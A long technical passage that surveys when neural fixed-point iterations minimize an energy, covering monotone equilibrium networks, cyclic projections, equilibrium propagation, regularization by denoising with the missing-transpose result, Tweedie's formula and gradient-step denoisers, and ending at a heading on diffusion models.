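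dᵀ(I − W)d = m‖d‖² + ‖Ad‖².

So (I − W)z is strongly monotone with margin m, and training can change A and B freely without losing this property. Conversely, every W with this margin has the stated form, because any symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues equals AᵀA for some A.

The margin rules out a second fixed point. Suppose u and v are both fixed points. The corresponding slopes of φ differ by −(I − W)(u − v). Slopes of a convex function are monotone, so the inner product of this difference with u − v is at least zero. But by the margin it is also at most −m‖u − v‖², so u = v.

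If B = 0, then W is symmetric, and the fixed point minimizes the convex function F from the previous section. If B is not symmetric, (I − W)z is no longer a gradient, though in special cases rescaling the units makes it one. For a case where rescaling cannot help, take ReLU units with

W = [[0, −0.4], [0.4, 0]] and b = (1, 1).

This is the form above with m = 1, A = 0 and one nonzero entry in B. Unit 2 inhibits unit 1, and unit 1 excites unit 2. The equations z₁ = 1 − 0.4z₂ and z₂ = 1 + 0.4z₁ give the fixed point (0.52, 1.21).

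At this point, z₁ minimizes ½z₁² + 0.4z₁z₂ − z₁ for the given z₂, and z₂ minimizes ½z₂² − 0.4z₁z₂ − z₂ for the given z₁. The point does not minimize the sum of these two losses. The z₁z₂ terms cancel in the sum, so its minimum is at (1, 1).

| Updates | State | Sum of the two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | −1 |
| 2 | (0.6, 1.4) | −0.84 |
| 3 | (0.44, 1.24) | −0.81 |
| 4 | (0.50, 1.18) | −0.86 |
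| Limit | (0.52, 1.21) | −0.86 |

The first update reaches the exact minimum of the sum, and the second moves away from it. Raising b₁ by 0.1 raises z₂ by 0.034, but raising b₂ by 0.1 lowers z₁ by 0.034, and these opposite signs also rule out any energy of the form E(z) − bᵀz. If both weights were −0.4, the fixed point would be (0.71, 0.71) and would minimize ½‖z‖² + 0.4z₁z₂ − z₁ − z₂ over nonnegative states.

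The existence of a unique fixed point does not guarantee that repetition finds it. With W = [[0, −2], [2, 0]] and b = (3, 1), the margin is still one and the fixed point is (0.2, 1.4). But a run from (0, 0) ends up cycling forever through (0, 3), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 3). Winston and Kolter point out that damping cures this. For ReLU, the damped update is

z ← σ((1 − α)z + α(Wz + b)).

If I − W stretches vectors by at most a factor ℓ, this update is a contraction whenever α is below 2m/ℓ². In the example the limit is 0.4, and with α = 0.2 each update shrinks the distance to the fixed point by at least a tenth. For other activations, the damped update uses the proximal map of αφ.

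On a fully trained image classifier, the damped update failed to converge for α above 0.125. Winston and Kolter therefore trained with Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for every positive α but needs the inverse of I + α(I − W). A version with 172,000 parameters classified 74.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 58.9% for the best comparison model of that size, which follows a learned differential equation. A version with about a million parameters, trained on augmented data, reached 89.0%. When Winston and Kolter used Broyden's method instead, training diverged within a few epochs, even with monotone weights. These comparisons are evidence for combining monotone weights with a suitable solver, but they do not show how much the antisymmetric part adds to accuracy.

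Later work widened the class. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) measures monotonicity with a weighted inner product, which admits more weight matrices. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) allows the resolvent of any maximal monotone operator as the activation, so the activation need not come from a penalty function.

### Projecting onto three sets

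A layer with fixed weights might still minimize some function nobody has thought of. For one classical iteration, mathematicians have ruled out a whole class of objectives, however complicated. This iteration projects a point onto several convex sets in turn, each time moving it to the nearest point of the set. A projection is the proximal map of the function that is zero on the set and infinite elsewhere, so each step on its own solves a minimization problem.

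Projecting back and forth between two convex sets that do not meet minimizes the distance between a point in one set and a point in the other. Cheney and Goldstein showed in 1959 that the fixed points of projecting onto the second set and then onto the first are the points of the first set nearest to the second. Each projection lowers the distance between the latest two points, and this distance converges to its minimum if the space has finitely many dimensions and one of the sets is closed and bounded.

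With three sets, the iteration settles into a cycle of points y₁, y₂ and y₃, one in each set, such that

y₃ = P₃y₁, y₂ = P₂y₃ and y₁ = P₁y₂,

where Pᵢ is the projection onto set i. Gubin, Polyak and Raik proved in 1967 that such a cycle exists if one of the sets is bounded.

Suppose a point is projected onto each side of an equilateral triangle in turn, going anticlockwise, and the sides have length 1. A point at distance t from the corner ahead lands t/2 past that corner, so it is then 1 − t/2 from the next one. In a cycle these two distances are equal, so t = 2/3 and each point lies a third of the way along its side. Projecting clockwise gives the mirror image. The perimeter of the triangle formed by the three points doesn't depend on the order of projection. It is 1.73 at the cycle, but its minimum is 1.5, at the midpoints of the sides.

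Several such candidates had failed before Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011) proved, in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, that none can succeed. For three or more sets in two or more dimensions, no single function Φ(y₁, y₂, …), minimized with each yᵢ in its set, has exactly the cycles as its minimizers for every choice of closed convex sets. This holds even if Φ is allowed to be discontinuous.

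The proof starts with a function φ of a single point. Suppose that on every closed convex set, φ has its only minimum at the point nearest to the origin. Then φ(x) < φ(y) whenever x is closer to the origin than y. The proof connects y to x by a spiral of short straight segments. Each segment runs from the current point to its projection onto a ray at a slightly different angle. The end of the segment is its nearest point to the origin, so φ is lower there than at the start. With enough segments, the distance to the origin shrinks very little along the spiral. For example, a half turn in 100 segments keeps 95% of it. The spiral can thus reach the ray through x while still farther out than x, and a last segment straight inwards ends at x.

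It follows that φ is constant on almost every circle around the origin. All values on a smaller circle lie below all values on a larger one, so the ranges of values on different circles cannot overlap. If φ varies on a circle, its values there span an interval of positive length, and only countably many disjoint intervals of positive length fit on a line. The same argument applies to spheres in higher dimensions.

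Suppose that a function Φ with the required property exists for three sets. Let the first set contain only the origin and the second only a point z at distance 1 from it. For any third set, the only cycle has y₁ = 0, y₂ = z and y₃ = the point of the third set nearest the origin. So Φ(0, z, ·) is a function of the kind just described, and so is Φ(0, −z, ·). Choose a radius ρ above 1 at which both are constant.

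Next, let the second set be the whole segment from −z to z. If the third set contains only ρz, the cycle is (0, z, ρz), which gives the first inequality below. If the third set contains only −ρz, the cycle is (0, −z, −ρz), which gives the second:

Φ(0, z, ρz) < Φ(0, −z, ρz)

Φ(0, −z, −ρz) < Φ(0, z, −ρz)

ρz and −ρz lie on the same circle, so replacing one with the other in the last position does not change Φ. The second inequality therefore becomes Φ(0, −z, ρz) < Φ(0, z, ρz), which contradicts the first. The same argument covers more than three sets if each additional set contains only the origin.

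The condition "for every choice of closed convex sets" is essential, because for any one choice a suitable function always exists, such as one that is zero on the cycles and one everywhere else. A restricted family of sets can also have a common objective. For example, if the sets in each choice share at least one point, every cycle is a shared point repeated, and these cycles are exactly the minimizers of the sum of the squared distances between the yᵢ. The theorem rules out a single function for all choices in which the sets act only as constraints. Such a function would be analogous to one objective that covers all inputs of a network whose input changes the constraints.

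*Fixed Point Strategies in Data Science* explains that the cycles can still be interpreted as equilibria of a game. Player i must stay in set i and tries to be as close as possible to player i + 1, with the last player following the first. The cycle is a Nash equilibrium of this game and solves a monotone inclusion. The coupling runs one way around the ring, as in Xie and colleagues' equilibrium networks with three or more blocks.

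A small change to the iteration restores an objective. Baillon and colleagues show that if each point moves to the projection of the average of the other points, the iteration minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the points. In the triangle, this leads to the midpoints. Very small steps also usually bring the limits close to a minimum. Censor and Zaknoon (2018), in *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems*, review methods in which each step covers only a fraction λ of the way to the next set. De Pierro conjectured in 2001 that as λ goes to zero, the limits approach a point that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the sets. Baillon and colleagues proved the conjecture under a mild geometric condition, but Cominetti, Roshchina and Williamson later constructed three sets in three-dimensional space for which it fails.

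### Training without an energy

The formula for training a deep equilibrium model never required an energy. If C is the error of the output, then

dC/dθ = (∂f/∂θ)ᵀ (J_rᵀ)⁻¹ ∇C.

Software can solve the linear system with J_rᵀ by carrying errors backwards through the network. A physical device that computes by settling into a steady state may have no circuit for this. Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proposed equilibrium propagation for such devices in 2017. The network first settles at its fixed point z*. A weak force −β∇C then nudges the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again nearby. If r is the gradient of an energy E, the change in ∂E/∂θ between the two states, divided by β, approaches dC/dθ as β goes to zero.

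The nudged state satisfies r(z) + β∇C = 0, so to first order the nudge moves the state by −βJ_r⁻¹∇C. This displacement contains J_r⁻¹ instead of the (J_rᵀ)⁻¹ in the formula. The two are equal when J_r is symmetric, which is also the condition for equal responses to pushes.

In 2018 Scellier and colleagues nevertheless applied the same rule to networks without an energy. *Training nonlinear optical neural networks with Scattering Backpropagation* (2025) explains that the angle between their estimate and the true gradient depends on how symmetric the Jacobian is. *Thermodynamic Networks* (2026) contains a similar result for physical networks away from thermal equilibrium, where the error is proportional to the antisymmetric part.

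The spiralling map shows how large the error in the estimated gradient can be. If we add an adjustable constant b to its update and let C = z₁, the true gradient of C with respect to b is (1.22, −0.98), so raising b₂ by one lowers the final z₁ by 0.98. The nudging rule gives (1.22, 0.98), which has the wrong sign for b₂. The two vectors are 77 degrees apart, twice the 39 degrees by which the residual is turned. If the residual turns by more than 45 degrees, the vectors are more than 90 degrees apart, and gradient descent using the estimate increases C.

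In *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems*, Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues (2026) remove this error with a method they call Asymmetric EP. It adds the term 2K(z − z*) to the force during the nudged phase, where K is the antisymmetric part of J_r at z*. The term is zero at z*, so it doesn't move the original fixed point, but it changes the Jacobian of the residual there from J_r to J_r − 2K, which is J_rᵀ. In the running example, this makes the nudged run spiral in the opposite direction. The displacement now gives the correct gradient in the limit of small β, and using nudges of both β and −β cancels the leading error.

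Their second method, Dyadic EP, uses two copies u and v of the state and the function

H(u, v) = (u − v)·r((u + v)/2).

The first copy moves to lower H and the second moves to raise it, so their joint fixed point is again a saddle. The average of the copies follows the original dynamics. Without a nudge the copies coincide. With a nudge, their difference settles at −β(J_rᵀ)⁻¹∇C, which is the signal used for training. Scurria and colleagues conclude that the variational principle behind equilibrium propagation is universal. That is true of the training method, but H is not an objective for the original iteration, because it is zero whenever the two copies agree and so does not rank the states of the original network.

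Scurria and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST. They fixed the ratio of the size of the antisymmetric part of the recurrent weight matrix to the size of the whole matrix, so 0 means symmetric weights and 1 means purely antisymmetric ones. When all weights were trained, Asymmetric EP reached 93.8% accuracy at a ratio of 0 and 94.9% at 0.875, and it still learned at 1. The uncorrected rule worked at low ratios but collapsed at around 0.8, and at 1 it scored 8%, no better than guessing. When only the input weights and an overall scale could change, the rule collapsed at around 0.5. The uncorrected rule drove strongly asymmetric pairs of units towards states where they responded weakly, which made the Jacobian more symmetric than the weights. This probably explains part of the difference between the two thresholds.

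A second experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, to compare networks with and without an energy. The symmetric networks used the same weights in both directions. The asymmetric ones had fixed random backward weights, so both had the same number of trained weights. The table gives test accuracy for two kinds of dynamics after 50 passes through the data.

| Dynamics | Symmetric, original method | Asymmetric, Asymmetric EP | Asymmetric, uncorrected rule |
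|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield | 84.3% | 86.8% | 85.2% |
| Predictive coding | 84.8% | 86.2% | 80.7% |

Giving up the energy function improved accuracy by one to three percentage points. Ordinary backpropagation in a feedforward network reached 87.4%. The networks were small and the task was easy, but the results show that a network can learn well without an energy function.

The largest test used a nine-layer feedforward network on CIFAR-10. Backpropagation and Dyadic EP both reached 90.7% accuracy and Asymmetric EP reached 89.7%, while the uncorrected rule ended at chance, 10%. In a feedforward network, the nudge at the output cannot reach earlier layers without the correction. This experiment confirms that the computed gradients are accurate in a deep network. It is weaker evidence about recurrent balance, because a single forward pass gives the fixed point of a feedforward network.

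Asymmetry also affects whether a network settles. Scurria and colleagues note that large random weight matrices with independent entries have eigenvalues spread over a disc in the complex plane, while symmetric matrices with entries of the same size have real eigenvalues that extend twice as far. An asymmetric network can therefore start with weights about twice as large as a symmetric one's without becoming unstable, but its complex eigenvalues cause oscillations. In fully connected networks with a ratio of 0.7, training reduced the oscillations, and accuracy on handwritten digits was 96.3% when the input weights were as large overall as the recurrent ones. With input weights a hundredth of that size, accuracy fell to 36.3%. To apply the correction in hardware, a device must store the first fixed point and have physical connections in both directions. Scurria and colleagues leave open how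 the device would produce the corrective force.

Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, avoid the asymmetry by changing how the network reaches its fixed point. They give each layer in a loop its own state and define the energy as half the sum of the squared differences between each state and the value predicted from the layer before. The energy is zero exactly at the fixed point of the corresponding deep equilibrium model. Because the states follow the energy's gradient, the original form of equilibrium propagation applies. A version that repeats this process in stages solved 99.3% of a collection of hard sudokus.

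For a loop with one layer, this energy is ½‖r(z)‖² and the state moves with velocity −J_rᵀr(z). With the residual of the spiralling map, the velocity is −0.41z, which points straight at the origin. The spiral and this straight path end at the same fixed point, but only the straight path follows the negative gradient of the squared residual. A network can therefore find the fixed point of f by gradient descent even when f is not itself a gradient step.

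## Image denoisers used as update maps

A denoiser is a function f that takes a noisy image and returns a cleaner one. In image restoration, one research group proposed an explicit objective for an iteration that applies a denoiser at every update, and another group tested whether the iteration minimizes it. The state z is now an image, written as a list of pixel values.

The task is to recover an image from measurements y = Bz + noise, where the matrix B might describe the blur of a camera. Many images fit the same measurements, so a common approach is to minimize

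‖Bz − y‖²/(2σ²) + λρ(z).

The first term measures the misfit to the data (σ² is the noise variance), the penalty ρ is low for realistic images, and λ sets its weight. A good penalty is hard to write down, but many good denoisers exist. In 2013 Venkatakrishnan, Bouman and Wohlberg took a standard algorithm that alternates between the two terms and replaced the step for ρ with a denoiser. This "plug-and-play" method restored images well, but for most denoisers nobody knew which penalty, if any, it was minimizing.

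### A penalty made from a denoiser

Romano, Elad and Milanfar (2016), in *The Little Engine that Could*, proposed to build the penalty from the denoiser itself:

ρ(z) = ½zᵀ(z − f(z)).

They called the approach regularization by denoising. The penalty is half the inner product of the image with the residual r(z) = z − f(z). It is low if z is nearly a fixed point of the denoiser, or if the part that f removes is uncorrelated with the image, as noise would be. They argued that the gradient of ρ is simply r(z). Gradient descent on the whole objective then needs only one call to the denoiser per update:

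z ← z − μ[Bᵀ(Bz − y)/σ² + λ(z − f(z))],

where μ is the step size.

Romano and colleagues assumed that f is locally homogeneous, so f((1 + ε)z) = (1 + ε)f(z) for small ε. Brightening the image slightly then brightens the output by the same factor. Differentiating with respect to ε gives J_f z = f(z). They took the gradient of zᵀf(z) to be f(z) + J_f z, which equals 2f(z) under this assumption, and so obtained z − f(z) as the gradient of ρ. They also assumed that the spectral radius of J_f is at most one, and concluded that ρ is convex and that the iteration finds the global minimum for most restoration problems. Tests on five denoisers appeared to confirm both assumptions, and the method gave state-of-the-art results in deblurring images and increasing their resolution.

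### The missing transpose

By the product rule, the derivative of zᵀf(z) with respect to pixel n is fₙ(z) + Σᵢ zᵢ ∂fᵢ/∂zₙ. The sum runs down a column of the Jacobian, so it is an entry of J_fᵀz and not of J_f z. The true gradient, as Reehorst and Schniter showed, is therefore

∇ρ(z) = z − ½f(z) − ½J_fᵀz.

Homogeneity determines J_f z but not J_fᵀz. For a homogeneous denoiser, the claimed gradient is correct exactly when J_f is symmetric.

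Romano and colleagues took the assumption about the spectral radius to guarantee that the denoiser never magnifies an image. That guarantee also relies on the Jacobian being symmetric. The map f(z) = (0.5z₁ + 2z₂, 0.5z₂) from an earlier section has a spectral radius of 0.5 but magnifies some inputs.

No other penalty can take the place of ρ. If f is homogeneous, then r(tz) = t·r(z), and the line integral that recovers an energy from its gradient gives

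∫₀¹ r(tz)·z dt = ½zᵀr(z) = ρ(z).

So ρ is the only function, up to a constant, whose gradient could be r, and if its gradient is not r, then no function has the gradient r. The theorem of Reehorst and Schniter, described earlier, gives the same conclusion for asymmetric denoisers that are not homogeneous. Including the data term doesn't change this, because that term is already a gradient, so the sum can be a gradient only if r is one.

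The spiralling map can serve as a toy denoiser for two-pixel images. Let B = I, σ = λ = 1 and y = (1, 0). The penalty is then ρ(z) = 0.25‖z‖², and the supposed objective has its minimum of 0.167 at (0.67, 0). But the iteration's fixed point is (0.62, 0.17), where the objective is 0.189, so a run that starts at the minimum moves away from it and ends at a higher value.

### Measuring six denoisers

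Reehorst and Schniter tested six denoisers on 17 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, cut from the centres of standard test images. Wavelet thresholding shrinks an image's coefficients in a fixed basis. The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it. Non-local means averages pixels with similar surroundings, and BM3D stacks similar patches and filters them together. TNRD and DnCNN are trained neural networks.

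The first column of numbers gives the asymmetry ratio of J_f, which ranges from 0 to 4. The other two give the errors of formulas for ∇ρ, measured as the squared difference from a numerical gradient divided by the squared size of that gradient. The formula z − ½J_f z − ½J_fᵀz is exact for every homogeneous denoiser, whether or not J_f is symmetric, so its error comes only from the denoisers not being exactly homogeneous.

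| Denoiser | Asymmetry | Error of z − f(z) | Error of z − ½J_f z − ½J_fᵀz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet thresholding | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| Median filter | 1.50 | 0.904 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Non-local means | 0.250 | 0.829 | 0.045 |
| BM3D | 1.22 | 0.790 | 0.447 |
| TNRD | 0.0378 | 0.416 | 0.356 |
| DnCNN | 0.0172 | 1.76 | 1.69 |

The true gradient formula had errors below 10⁻¹² for all six.

For the median filter, the whole error comes from asymmetry in the Jacobian, because scaling an image scales its medians by the same factor and the filter is therefore homogeneous. Each output pixel copies one input pixel from its block. The Jacobian is symmetric only if, whenever output pixel i copies input pixel j, output pixel j also copies input pixel i. Ignoring ties and borders, a ratio of 1.50 means that about a quarter of the pixels keep their own value or swap values with another pixel.

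Wavelet thresholding has a symmetric Jacobian, so its error comes entirely from its failure to be homogeneous. Take a single coefficient z = 100 and a rule f that subtracts 1 from it. Then J_f z = 100 and f(z) = 99, and the difference between them is as large as the residual z − f(z) = 1. Near this value, ρ(z) = z/2 has slope 0.5, half the claimed gradient of 1. The energy z − ½, which is the Moreau envelope of the penalty |u| in this range, has the correct slope.

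The original test of homogeneity could not detect this problem because it compared f((1 + ε)z) with (1 + ε)f(z). These differ by approximately ε(J_f z − f(z)), which is small when ε is small, even if J_f z and f(z) are not close. For wavelet thresholding, Reehorst and Schniter measured a squared relative error of 2 × 10⁻⁸ in that test with ε = 0.001, but 0.02 when they compared J_f z with f(z) directly.

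If homogeneity fails, the formula ½zᵀ(z − f(z)) does not give an energy with gradient r, but another energy might. An asymmetric Jacobian rules out every such energy. For both neural networks, most of the error comes from failed homogeneity. Reehorst and Schniter say that every Jacobian except that of wavelet thresholding is far from symmetric. This is debatable for DnCNN, because the antisymmetric part makes up only about 0.4% of the squared size of its Jacobian. The theorem still applies to DnCNN, because any asymmetry rules out an energy with gradient r.

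They also recorded a complete run that used the median filter to denoise a picture of a starfish. The fixed-point error approached zero, but the supposed objective did not fall. Because this filter is homogeneous, asymmetry alone explains the mismatch.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem refutes the gradient claim, but the iteration may still lower some other function. For one version of the algorithm, Reehorst and Schniter proved convergence whenever a fixed point exists and the denoiser never increases the distance between two images. Their proof implies that every update that moves the state brings it closer to each fixed point, so the squared distance to any fixed point is a Lyapunov function. The proof doesn't require symmetry, but trained denoisers generally violate its distance condition for some pairs of images.

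The metric claim can also survive. Non-local means gives pixel j the weight wᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ/Sᵢ in the average for pixel i, where sᵢⱼ measures the similarity of their surroundings and Sᵢ is the sum of these similarities over j. Since sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ, the weights satisfy Sᵢwᵢⱼ = Sⱼwⱼᵢ, which is the condition for becoming symmetric after rescaling. If the weights stay fixed during the run, the residual is a gradient step on

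¼ Σᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²

in a geometry that weights pixel i by Sᵢ. Recomputing the weights from each new image breaks this argument. *Unsupervised approaches based on optimal transport and convex analysis for inverse problems* (2023) reports that researchers have proved convergence of an objective for plug-and-play methods with denoisers of this type.

An iteration can also restore images well without any known objective. Reehorst and Schniter compared several algorithms for deblurring the starfish by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of closeness to the clean image, given in decibels (dB), where higher is better. With TNRD as the denoiser, an accelerated version reached 30 dB in about 15 updates, while the original algorithms took about 50, but it never quite settled and appeared to end in a cycle. With wavelet thresholding, for which an objective exists, all versions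 converged, but the final images were more than 1 dB worse than those around update 20, so having an objective did not guarantee that running to convergence would give the best image.

### Tweedie's formula

The denoiser with the lowest possible mean squared error returns the average of all clean images that could have produced z, weighted by their probability given z. For Gaussian noise of variance ν, this ideal denoiser is

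f(z) = z + ν∇ln p(z),

where p is the probability density of noisy images. Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula.

The identity ∇log p(z) = (f(z) − z)/ν follows from writing p(z) as an average, over clean images u, of Gaussian bumps with variance ν centred at u. The gradient of each bump at z is its value there times (u − z)/ν, so ∇p(z) is the average of these products. Dividing by p(z) gives ∇log p(z), which is therefore the average of (u − z)/ν over clean images given z. This equals (f(z) − z)/ν because f(z) is the average of u given z.

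The residual of the ideal denoiser is therefore the gradient of the energy −ν ln p(z), which is low where noisy images are common. Differentiating again shows that J_f is 1/ν times the covariance matrix of the possible clean images given z, so it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. By the earlier results, applying the denoiser lowers the energy whenever it changes the image, and the denoiser is the proximal map of some penalty.

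If a clean pixel is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the ideal denoiser is f(z) = tanh(z/ν). For ν = 0.5, this is the one-unit memory z ← tanh(2z). More generally, if there are finitely many possible clean images, all equally likely and with the same norm, the ideal denoiser is the attention update of *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* with the images as keys and β = 1/ν. The denoiser's energy and the attention update's energy are equal up to a constant. These denoisers are not homogeneous, but Tweedie's formula doesn't require homogeneity.

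The formula holds for every distribution of clean images, so any asymmetry in the Jacobian of a network trained to minimize squared error under Gaussian noise is approximation error. It also implies that neither the median filter nor BM3D is the ideal denoiser for any distribution of images. Even a network with accurate outputs can have a Jacobian that is far from symmetric. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000z₂) to the first output changes that output by at most 0.01 but changes one entry of the Jacobian by as much as 10.

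### Explanations without an objective

Reehorst and Schniter used Tweedie's formula to explain why regularization by denoising works. The gradient ∇ln p is called the score. Pascal Vincent had shown in 2011 that training a denoiser on squared error amounts to fitting (f(z) − z)/ν to the score. With λ = 1/ν, the fixed-point equation

Bᵀ(Bz − y)/σ² + λ(z − f(z)) = 0

thus approximates the condition for a most probable image, given the measurements and with p as the prior. *Image Denoising* (2023), a survey, likewise derives the same iteration both from the penalty ρ and from the score.

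Score matching explains why the fixed points tend to be good images, but it does not provide a function that the actual iteration decreases, because the learned field can have a rotational component that the true score lacks. The effect of this component depends on the size and direction of the approximation error at the points the iteration visits.

Buzzard, Sreehari and Bouman gave a different explanation for plug-and-play methods in 2018, which Reehorst and Schniter extended to regularization by denoising. A consensus equilibrium consists of an image z and a correction u such that

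z = F(z + u) and z = G(z − u).

In the plug-and-play method, F is the proximal map of the data term and G is the denoiser. F moves its input by −u and G moves its own by u, so the two corrections cancel. Regularization by denoising uses the same form of F, but in the simplest case G is the inverse of the map 2z − f(z).

The difference is clearest when the task is only to denoise y and the two terms have equal weight. Plug-and-play returns f(y), while regularization by denoising returns the image z halfway between y and f(z). In the toy example with the spiralling map, the results are (0.5, 0.4) and (0.62, 0.17), respectively. A consensus equilibrium, like a Nash equilibrium, defines the answer as a balance and doesn't need an objective. However, its equations restate the fixed-point condition, so they can't be used to predict whether a run reaches the balance or whether the image there is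 good.

### Denoisers built as gradient steps

Another response was to change the denoiser so that an objective exists. Regev Cohen and colleagues proposed this in 2021, as did *Gradient Step Denoiser for convergent Plug-and-Play* (Hurault, Leclaire and Papadakis, 2021). Both papers define the denoiser as f(z) = z − ∇g(z) for a learned function g, which makes its Jacobian symmetric.

Hurault and colleagues found that a network that outputs g directly denoises poorly. They instead used

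g(z) = ½‖z − N(z)‖²,

where N is an ordinary image-to-image network. The denoiser is then

f(z) = N(z) + J_Nᵀ(z − N(z)).

The denoiser takes a gradient step on the squared residual of a network N, and training adjusts N so that this step removes noise. Each call needs a forward and a backward pass, which together took 10.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 6.3 milliseconds for the same network without the constraint.

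The constraint did not reduce image quality. The gradient-step denoiser matched or slightly exceeded the PSNR of the unconstrained network with the same architecture. Its PSNR was about 0.05 dB below that of a larger unconstrained network, DRUNet, and about 0.5 dB above that of DnCNN. These differences are about 1% and 12% in mean squared error.

For restoration, Hurault and colleagues alternate a gradient step on λg with the proximal map of the data term. If the data term is convex and the step size is below 1/(λL), where L bounds the absolute curvature of g, then the sum of λg and the data term never rises and the change between iterates shrinks to zero. Every limit point is stationary for the sum, but not necessarily a minimum. On most images L was slightly above one, just over what the starting step size allows. The algorithm therefore checks the objective after each update and shortens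 the step if the objective has not fallen enough, though it rarely had to shorten it. Regularization by denoising with an asymmetric denoiser can't use this check because it has no objective.

The table compares the restored images with those of DPIR, a plug-and-play method that uses the larger DRUNet for a few updates and can diverge if run for more. The values are PSNR in decibels, averaged over ten test images.

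| Task | DPIR | Gradient-step denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Deblurring, noise 0.01 | 32.50 | 32.33 |
| Deblurring, noise 0.03 | 28.91 | 28.90 |
| Deblurring, noise 0.05 | 27.42 | 27.44 |
| Increasing resolution, all settings | 26.11 | 26.19 |

The two methods differ in their networks and schedules, so the comparison with the same architecture is better evidence about the constraint itself.

Riccio, Ehrhardt and Benning (2022), in *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, tested the constraint in small equilibrium models. Their update combines the data gradient with a learned term Cᵀσ(Az + b), which is a gradient for suitable σ if C = A. They trained one version with C = A and another in which C started equal to A but could then differ from it. On the task of filling in the missing top third of handwritten digits, the constrained version worked in 117 of 225 hyperparameter settings and the free version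 in 73. The free version had about twice as many weights, and training stopped after an hour, so it may have failed in some settings because it was harder to train.

Requiring an energy function often lowered accuracy in the language models and classifiers of the earlier sections. Denoising is different because, by Tweedie's formula, the ideal denoiser is a gradient step. Requiring an energy function therefore rules out approximations with asymmetric Jacobians, but not the ideal denoiser.

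### Recent work

*Proximal Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play Optimization with Nonconvex Regularization* (2022) explains that a gradient-step denoiser is also the proximal map of an explicit penalty if the curvature of g stays below one in absolute value. Training can encourage this by penalizing large curvature. Herfeld, Denis de Senneville and colleagues (2025) found in *From the Gradient-Step Denoiser to the Proximal Denoiser* that this restriction slightly reduces quality at the higher noise levels used in training but improves it at noise levels far above the training range.

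Herfeld and colleagues also varied the strength of the denoiser while restoring low-resolution images. The algorithms converged at every strength, but when the denoiser was much too weak or too strong, the final image had a lower PSNR than the starting image. The iteration had lowered its objective but made the image worse, because the objective described good images poorly at those settings.

*Convergent Complex Quasi-Newton Proximal Methods for Gradient-Driven Denoisers* (2025) applies denoisers of this kind to magnetic resonance imaging, where slow convergence is now a main concern. In a 2025 survey, *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers*, Tan, Mukherjee and Tang still list guarantees for highly nonlinear denoisers among the open questions.

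In *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Denoiser Driven Iterative Regularization*, Bajpai, Giri and colleagues (2026) still use the original penalty, ½zᵀ(z − f(z)), as the basis for a new algorithm. They assume the denoiser has a symmetric Jacobian but acknowledge that popular denoisers do not. They suggest that score matching could replace this assumption without essentially changing their results. Two of the three denoisers in their experiments, the median filter and TNRD, had asymmetric Jacobians in the 2018 measurements.

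They also assume that the denoiser is homogeneous, that it is a contraction, and that the true image is one of its fixed points. These three assumptions can all hold only if the true image is zero everywhere, because a slightly brighter copy of any fixed point z* of a homogeneous denoiser is also a fixed point, and a contraction has only one. The convergence theorem therefore cannot explain the good reconstructions in their experiments.

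## Generative models that learn a field with resting points

A denoiser can also create new images. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. The network takes the state z and the current noise level t and estimates the score ∇ln pₜ(z), where pₜ is the density of images with that amount of noise. The run ends when the scheduled noise level reaches zero, even if more steps would change the state. A newer method, Equilibrium Matching, uses neither a noise level nor a schedule. It applies the same field at every step, and the state should come to rest at a finished image. This makes it a fixed-point iteration, and its inventors describe it as gradient descent on an implicit energy.

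### The earlier debate on diffusion models

The true score is a gradient at every noise level, but most diffusion networks output the score directly, and nothing keeps their Jacobians symmetric. Others define an energy and differentiate it, as the gradient-step denoiser does. Salimans and Ho (2021) compared the two designs in *Should EBMs Model the Energy or the Score?* and found that the energy-based one can perform just as well if the networks have a comparable structure.

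Chao and colleagues found a large difference instead. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an image classifier extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for two samplers, one that adjusts its number of network evaluations and one that always uses 1,000.

| Network | Evaluations chosen | FID, chosen number | FID, 1,000 evaluations |
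|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of an energy | 343 | 16.66 | 10.97 |
| Unconstrained | 170 | 7.48 | 2.50 |
| Unconstrained, with a penalty on asymmetry | 124 | 7.21 | 2.48 |

The penalty cut the number of evaluations by about a quarter and barely changed the FID. Chao and colleagues show in two-dimensional examples that rotation sends the state on a detour, which could explain the saving. However, the unconstrained network had little rotation to remove, since the antisymmetric part made up only 0.19% of the squared size of its Jacobian. The average of ½‖J − Jᵀ‖² was 188 million, but mostly because the score becomes very large near the end of a run.

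Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On Gauge Freedom, Conservativity and Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Diffusion Models*, explain why rotation can be harmless. Suppose that a network outputs ∇ln p + w in place of the true score ∇ln p. With a sampler that adds no noise of its own, the generated images have exactly the right distribution if

∇·(p w) = 0

at every noise level, which means that w carries as much probability into each small region as out of it. For a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances s₁ and s₂, one such field is

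w(z) = (−s₁z₂, s₂z₁).

The field w moves each point along an elliptical contour of p and leaves the density unchanged. It is not a gradient, because the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian have opposite signs. A conservative field produces the wrong images if it is the gradient of the wrong function. Being conservative is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for exact sampling.

That result concerns the distribution of many outputs after a run of fixed length. Equilibrium Matching also requires each run to slow down at an image, and for this the restriction to gradients has a drawback that it doesn't have in diffusion models.

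### One field for all noise levels

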